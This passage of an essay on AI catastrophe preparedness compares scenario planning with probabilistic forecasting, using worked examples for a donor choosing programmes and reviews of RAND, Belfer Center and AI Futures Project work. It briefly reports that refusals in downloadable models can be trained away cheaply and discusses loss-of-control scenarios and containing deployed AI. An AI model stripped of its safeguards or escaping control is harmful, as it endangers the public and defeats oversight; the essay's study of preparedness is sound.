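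They have a point if the comparison is with existential risk grants, since planning for food after a catastrophe got only a small share of Jaan Tallinn's 2025 round. The claim is harder to assess against all public spending, because hospitals, emergency services and backup power all make a country more resilient and nobody counts them as AI safety. One reason donors overlook defences that help against many disasters may be that no single frightening story is attached to them. Yet the players in RAND's games asked for such defences just after hearing very specific stories about rogue AI and engineered viruses.

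## How can scenarios and probabilities be used together?

A funder with a fixed budget has to compare defences that help in many disasters with work aimed at a single danger. Scenarios can show what each would achieve if a particular disaster struck, but how much to spend also depends on how likely the disaster is. Planners and forecasters have mostly worked apart. Forecasters can fairly complain that a planner may offer a minister four futures, from triumph to collapse, and leave her unsure which to prepare for. Planners can fairly object that when she wants to know how dangerous China will be in twenty years, a forecaster may give her the exact chance that a naval clash will kill two Americans by December.

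### Questions with dates

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposes a way to combine scenarios with probabilities. Analysts first describe several very different futures, then look for events in the next year or two that would be much more likely in some of those futures than in others. Forecasters put probabilities on these events, and the analysts revise their view of the futures as the forecasts change and the outcomes become known.

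Their example used four RAND scenarios for China in 2050. For the one in which China dominates the world, they suggested asking whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020. They also suggested asking whether China's economy would grow by more than 10 percent in 2023. Each question had to pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future perfectly could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will China threaten American interests?" fails because people disagree about what counts as a threat.

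Taiwan kept the island, and China's economy grew by about 5 percent in 2023. We learn little about 2050 from either result, because neither would have been surprising in any of the four futures. A question is more useful if its answer would be surprising in at least one of them.

American intelligence agencies have done something similar since the early 1960s, when they began listing signs, such as large troop movements, that might come before a Soviet attack. Scoblic and Tetlock saw two weaknesses in such lists. Analysts tend to find signs of an attack they have already pictured, and they are poor at judging which events matter as they happen. Precise questions make it harder for analysts to see only what they expect, and a varied set of questions keeps any single sign from counting too much. A change in the forecasts can also give warning before anything has happened.

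### An AI scenario, step by step

Suppose that in December 2026 a foundation writes three scenarios for 2030. In Runaway, AI systems do nearly all AI research and progress speeds up sharply. In Steady, they do much of the work, but progress continues at about today's pace. In Stall, progress slows. The foundation's advisers give the three scenarios probabilities of 20, 50 and 30 percent. All numbers in this example are invented.

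The advisers now need an early event that would separate the futures. In RAND's April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own. The advisers turn this into a question: "By 31 December 2027, will an AI system complete at least 25 of these 50 three-week software projects without human help?" They think the chance of a yes is 90 percent in Runaway, 50 percent in Steady and 10 percent in Stall. The overall chance is

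0.20 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.46

Runaway contributes 0.18 of this 0.46, so a yes would raise its probability to 0.18 ÷ 0.46, or 39 percent.

| Future | Now | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway | 20% | 39% | 4% |
| Steady | 50% | 54% | 46% |
| Stall | 30% | 7% | 50% |

The foundation can learn something before 2028. If early results lead forecasters in March to raise the chance of a yes from 46 to 70 percent, the probability of Runaway rises to about 29 percent (0.70 × 0.39 + 0.30 × 0.04).

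The advisers would learn nothing from asking whether a new model will top some popular leaderboard by the summer, because one almost certainly will in all three futures. A second question about four-week projects would add little to the first, and an adviser who treated the two answers as independent evidence would change the probabilities too much.

The result also depends on the advisers' guesses about how likely a yes is in each future. Sarma and colleagues point out that automating more AI research may be necessary just to keep progress at its present pace. If so, a yes is quite likely in Steady too. If the advisers raised that probability from 50 to 80 percent, a yes would lift the probability of Runaway to only about 30 percent instead of 39.

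A larger difficulty is that Runaway is not a catastrophe. The question could help show whether AI research is speeding up, but the foundation would need other questions to learn whether people were losing control. Tetlock and his co-authors warned in 2022 that short-term forecasts help with existential risks only if the forecast events really are precursors and suggest something people could do. Nobody can check which events are precursors to human extinction, because there is no past case to study.

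Some groups have tried parts of the method. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, set up a project called Foretell to connect broad scenarios with crowd forecasts on narrow questions, as CSET's *Future Indices* explains. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited readers to forecast AI companies' revenues, test scores and public opinion for that year.

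### Two programmes and one budget

Better probabilities are useful to a donor only if they could change a decision. Suppose a donor can afford one of two programmes that cost the same. Scenarios A and B cannot both happen, and either would do 100 units of harm. Programme X would cut the harm from A by 40 percent and do nothing about B. Programme Y, which might be better hospitals or backup power, would cut the harm from either by 15 percent. The donor gives A a 5 percent chance and B a 20 percent chance, so the expected values are

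X: 0.05 × 40 = 2

Y: 0.05 × 15 + 0.20 × 15 = 3.75

The donor should choose Y. But then the donor spends an afternoon in a vivid exercise about A and leaves thinking that it has a 15 percent chance:

X: 0.15 × 40 = 6

Y: 0.15 × 15 + 0.20 × 15 = 5.25

X is now the better choice, although neither programme has changed. The switch comes at 12 percent, where both are worth 4.8.

The donor may be right to switch, since exercises can remind people of real dangers as well as inflate their estimates. But the donor rehearsed only A. If a second exercise had also tripled the estimate for B, to 60 percent, Y would be worth 11.25 and X would still be worth 6. Exaggerating both dangers equally would not change which programme looks better, though it would make both look better relative to the donor's other options.

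The same example shows what good forecasts would be worth. Suppose the donor thinks the probability of A is equally likely to be 5 or 15 percent. At the average of 10 percent, Y is worth 4.5 and X is worth 4, so the donor picks Y. If research could first settle which figure was right, the donor would pick Y at 5 percent, worth 3.75, and X at 15 percent, worth 6, for an average of 4.875. The research would therefore be worth up to 0.375, about a twelfth of Y's expected value. X is the better choice only above 12 percent, so research that could not push the estimate above that would be worth nothing for this decision.

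A donor who distrusts all these percentages can instead look for a programme that works tolerably in every scenario. With X, the worst case is scenario B, which causes the full 100 units of harm. With Y, the harm is 85 units in every scenario. A donor who wants to limit the worst outcome would therefore choose Y, whatever the probabilities.

But a donor could also want to limit regret, the gap between what the chosen programme prevented and what the other would have prevented. Choosing Y prevents 25 fewer units than X would have if A happens, while choosing X prevents only 15 fewer than Y would have if B happens, so this rule favours X.

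| Rule | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value, A at 5% | 2 | 3.75 | Y |
| Highest expected value, A at 15% | 6 | 5.25 | X |
| Smallest worst-case harm | 100 | 85 | Y |
| Smallest possible regret | 15 | 25 | X |

Rules that don't use probabilities are also sensitive to which scenarios are listed. If someone adds a scenario C that neither programme affects, the worst case is 100 units of harm under both, and the worst-case rule no longer favours either. Expected value seems the better guide where the probabilities are based on past observations, as they are for asteroids. Where they come mostly from judgment, it makes sense to check whether several rules support the same choice, and to be suspicious of a choice that depends on a single recent change of mind.

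### Preparing without a date

Sarma and colleagues lean towards choices that work in many futures. They want governments to start now on measures that would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring people who understand AI, testing AI systems independently and tracking their progress. They also want officials to say openly when a measure makes sense only if AGI is near, so that officials can revisit it later. One reason for this caution is that forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

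The review recommends basing different policies on different kinds of evidence. Security measures should be based on what AI systems can do in tests before release, because a model that could help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Governments can help workers as job losses appear, but they have to build the delivery system years ahead. Sarma and colleagues admit that many of their proposed preparations will not be ready if AGI arrives within a few years.

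They also suggest why officials make so little use of forecasts. An official who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance. Forecasters should therefore estimate the chance with and without the policy. For the donor choosing between X and Y, mistakes about what the programmes achieve matter as much as mistakes about A. If X would cut the harm from A by 30 percent instead of 40, it is worth only 4.5 even after the vivid exercise, and Y is again the better choice.

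The review recommends that governments set clear triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI doing more than half of all AI research, but it warns against responding to them automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and many other milestones, none of which dramatically changed policy on its own. The warning is sensible, because a threshold that looks important in one year may mean little two years later. But officials can easily ignore a trigger that leads only to more discussion. Governments could at least fix in advance who must meet, how soon, and which decisions they must make.

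### What a government must be able to do

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) leaves probabilities out of its method. It gives the example of Britain, where pandemic flu topped the government's list of risks from 2008 to 2020. The government's plans worked badly against COVID-19 because they did not anticipate people spreading a virus before having symptoms.

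Their method covers four kinds of AI crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, they choose three yes-or-no features and look for scenarios covering every combination of them. For cyberattacks, the features are whether anyone intended the harm, whether only a few people had access to the AI, and whether it acted without human approval. They then list 65 things a government might need to do, such as contain an AI system that people are already using. For each scenario, raters judge whether the action would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate how much good the action would do and how much harm it would do to others.

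In a pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 actions and concluded that a government could improvise only one of them. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. The main exception was a rule that counted only actions able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing AI systems already in use.

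If other experts confirmed this broad agreement, officials could start preparing before agreeing on the probabilities. But the team rated the actions itself, with at most two ratings each, and says it is not strongly committed to the ranking. The rules gave different results for X and Y, so anyone using them would need to check each time whether they agree.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the method is also less neutral than it looks, because the number of scenarios of each kind acts as a weight. The US government once planned for national emergencies with 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was also weighted toward terrorism. In the donor's case, adding up the harm prevented in one version each of A and B treats A and B as equally likely, and gives totals of 40 for X and 30 for Y. With three versions of A and one of B, the totals are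 120 and 60, and X looks twice as good as Y.

### Testing a plan by writing it out

A scenario can also test one plan in detail. In the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo challenge people who propose an AI policy to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether each country, company and leader has a reason to do what the story requires. Turner and Kokotajlo treat such a story as a minimum requirement for a policy, not as sufficient reason to adopt it.

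The AI Futures Project tried this on its own work while writing *AI 2040: Plan A*. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI could outperform the best programmers, but noticed that much of the technology for checking whether the other side had paused did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story and changed their own policy priorities. This is a rare documented case of a scenario changing a decision, although the people who changed their minds were its writers.

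Turner and Kokotajlo's argument about liability law is less convincing. They point out that making AI companies pay for harm would not settle OpenBrain's choice in AI 2027 between racing on and slowing down. But they concede that supporters of liability may be thinking mainly of criminals misusing AI, and for those supporters the story is about the wrong danger. To decide how much that matters, a legislator needs some idea of how likely each danger is.

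Turner and Kokotajlo recognise that readers cannot easily tell which parts of a story its authors are sure of, and that writing a story in detail may make it seem more likely. They recommend checking a policy against many other plausible futures. Even a long story can miss important possibilities. For example, a reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* noted that it leaves out a future in which the US government takes over the AI companies.

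### Rehearsing the aftermath

In a pre-mortem, people assume that a disaster has already happened and work out why. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published one about AI-enabled terrorism in October 2026. One of them, the computer scientist Stephen Casper, explained it in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. The researchers hope to help prevent such an attack or, if one happens, to better inform the debate afterwards so that it does not happen again.

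The team expects a major attack to involve either a company's own model with poor safeguards or a model that anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it and block any who seem suspicious. Once people have downloaded a model, they can train away its refusals for a few thousand dollars at most. Casper says about 15,000 models altered this way are already available on Hugging Face.

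Like RAND's games, a pre-mortem cannot show how likely the disaster it imagines is. Casper told the *Gazette* that something would eventually happen and that the risks were credible within months or a year or two, which is too vague to score. Other parts of the team's work would make better forecasting questions. The team counts an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A forecaster would only have to add a date and define how much help from AI makes an attack "AI-enabled". Casper also thought a downloadable model might match the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, which people can soon check.

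Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have also been privately working through disaster scenarios, partly to prepare for the political fight that would follow, according to an Axios report that the website Ya Libnan republished as *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026). They think the most likely trigger is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. They assume that Democrats would try to shut AI down quickly but would struggle, because the economy depends heavily on AI investment and many dangerous models are already free to download.

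The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress quickly. Executives believe that regulation cannot pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. Lawmakers would certainly need technical advice in such a crisis, but they would get it from the companies they were deciding whether to restrict. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) had instead recommended that these companies use scenarios to find dangers before training or releasing a model. They advised combining scenarios with expert forecasts and making sure that the results affected decisions.

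Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said its scenarios "are not treated as inevitable", and Anthropic declined to comment. If the companies published probabilities for an attack above the Belfer team's thresholds by October 2027, outsiders could later judge how well the companies had understood the danger.

### Do people decide better?

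Most of these methods are too new to have a track record. Scoblic and Tetlock noted in 2020 that forecasters saw no consistent evidence for the benefits of scenario planning. The evidence for forecasting is stronger, since Tetlock's best forecasters scored 30 percent better than CIA analysts with access to secret information. But that result concerned short-term questions, and nobody seems to have run a comparable trial of scenarios and forecasts together. The journal *Foresight* built a special section around the proposal to combine the two in 2021, and Tetlock and Scoblic returned to the subject in the next issue with *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021).

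Some controlled studies have tested scenario planning, mostly in business research. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after building scenarios. That is usually an improvement, because people's ranges tend to be too narrow. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that management students who used scenario planning were less easily swayed by how a choice was worded. In 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues found that working through several scenarios made professionals favour more flexible options when judging long-term transport investments.

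In a 2010 test of pre-mortems, Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked people to assess a plan for handling a flu epidemic. Those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who listed its strengths and weaknesses.

These experiments show that the methods can change how people think, but none tracked a decision long enough to find out whether it was good. Wider ranges, flexible plans and lower confidence are improvements only for people who started out overconfident. The trial by Mellers and colleagues did measure accuracy and found a modest gain from scenario training, but its forecasters did not allocate funding.

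Researchers can also test a scenario method on past events. Abdelwahed and colleagues gave a computer program the relations between six countries on 1 January 2021 and had it generate every outcome it could reach within five events. These scenarios put 5 of the 15 possible pairs of countries at war, including all three pairs that went to war in the next five years. Someone choosing five pairs at random would include all three only about 2 percent of the time. But anyone who followed the news in 2021 could have done much better than chance, and the researchers published their rules in 2026, when they knew which wars had broken out. In a second test, the program's scenarios included the blocking of the Suez Canal in 2021 and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea in 2023, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024.

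A foundation could test how scenarios and forecasts affect its funding by running an experiment with its own grant panels. It could give thirty panels the same applications and randomly choose which disaster each panel read a vivid scenario about. Half the panels would also get forecasts and a list of other scenarios. If panels that read about a plague gave much more to biosecurity than panels that read about AI, the foundation would know that the choice of scenario was influencing its grants. If the difference was smaller among panels that also got the forecasts and the list, the foundation would have a good reason to keep using both. It would not have to wait for a catastrophe to learn this, though panels that agreed with one another could still all be wrong. To test for that, researchers would have to use dangers such as floods and cyberattacks, which happen often enough to show within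 a few years whether the money went to the right places.
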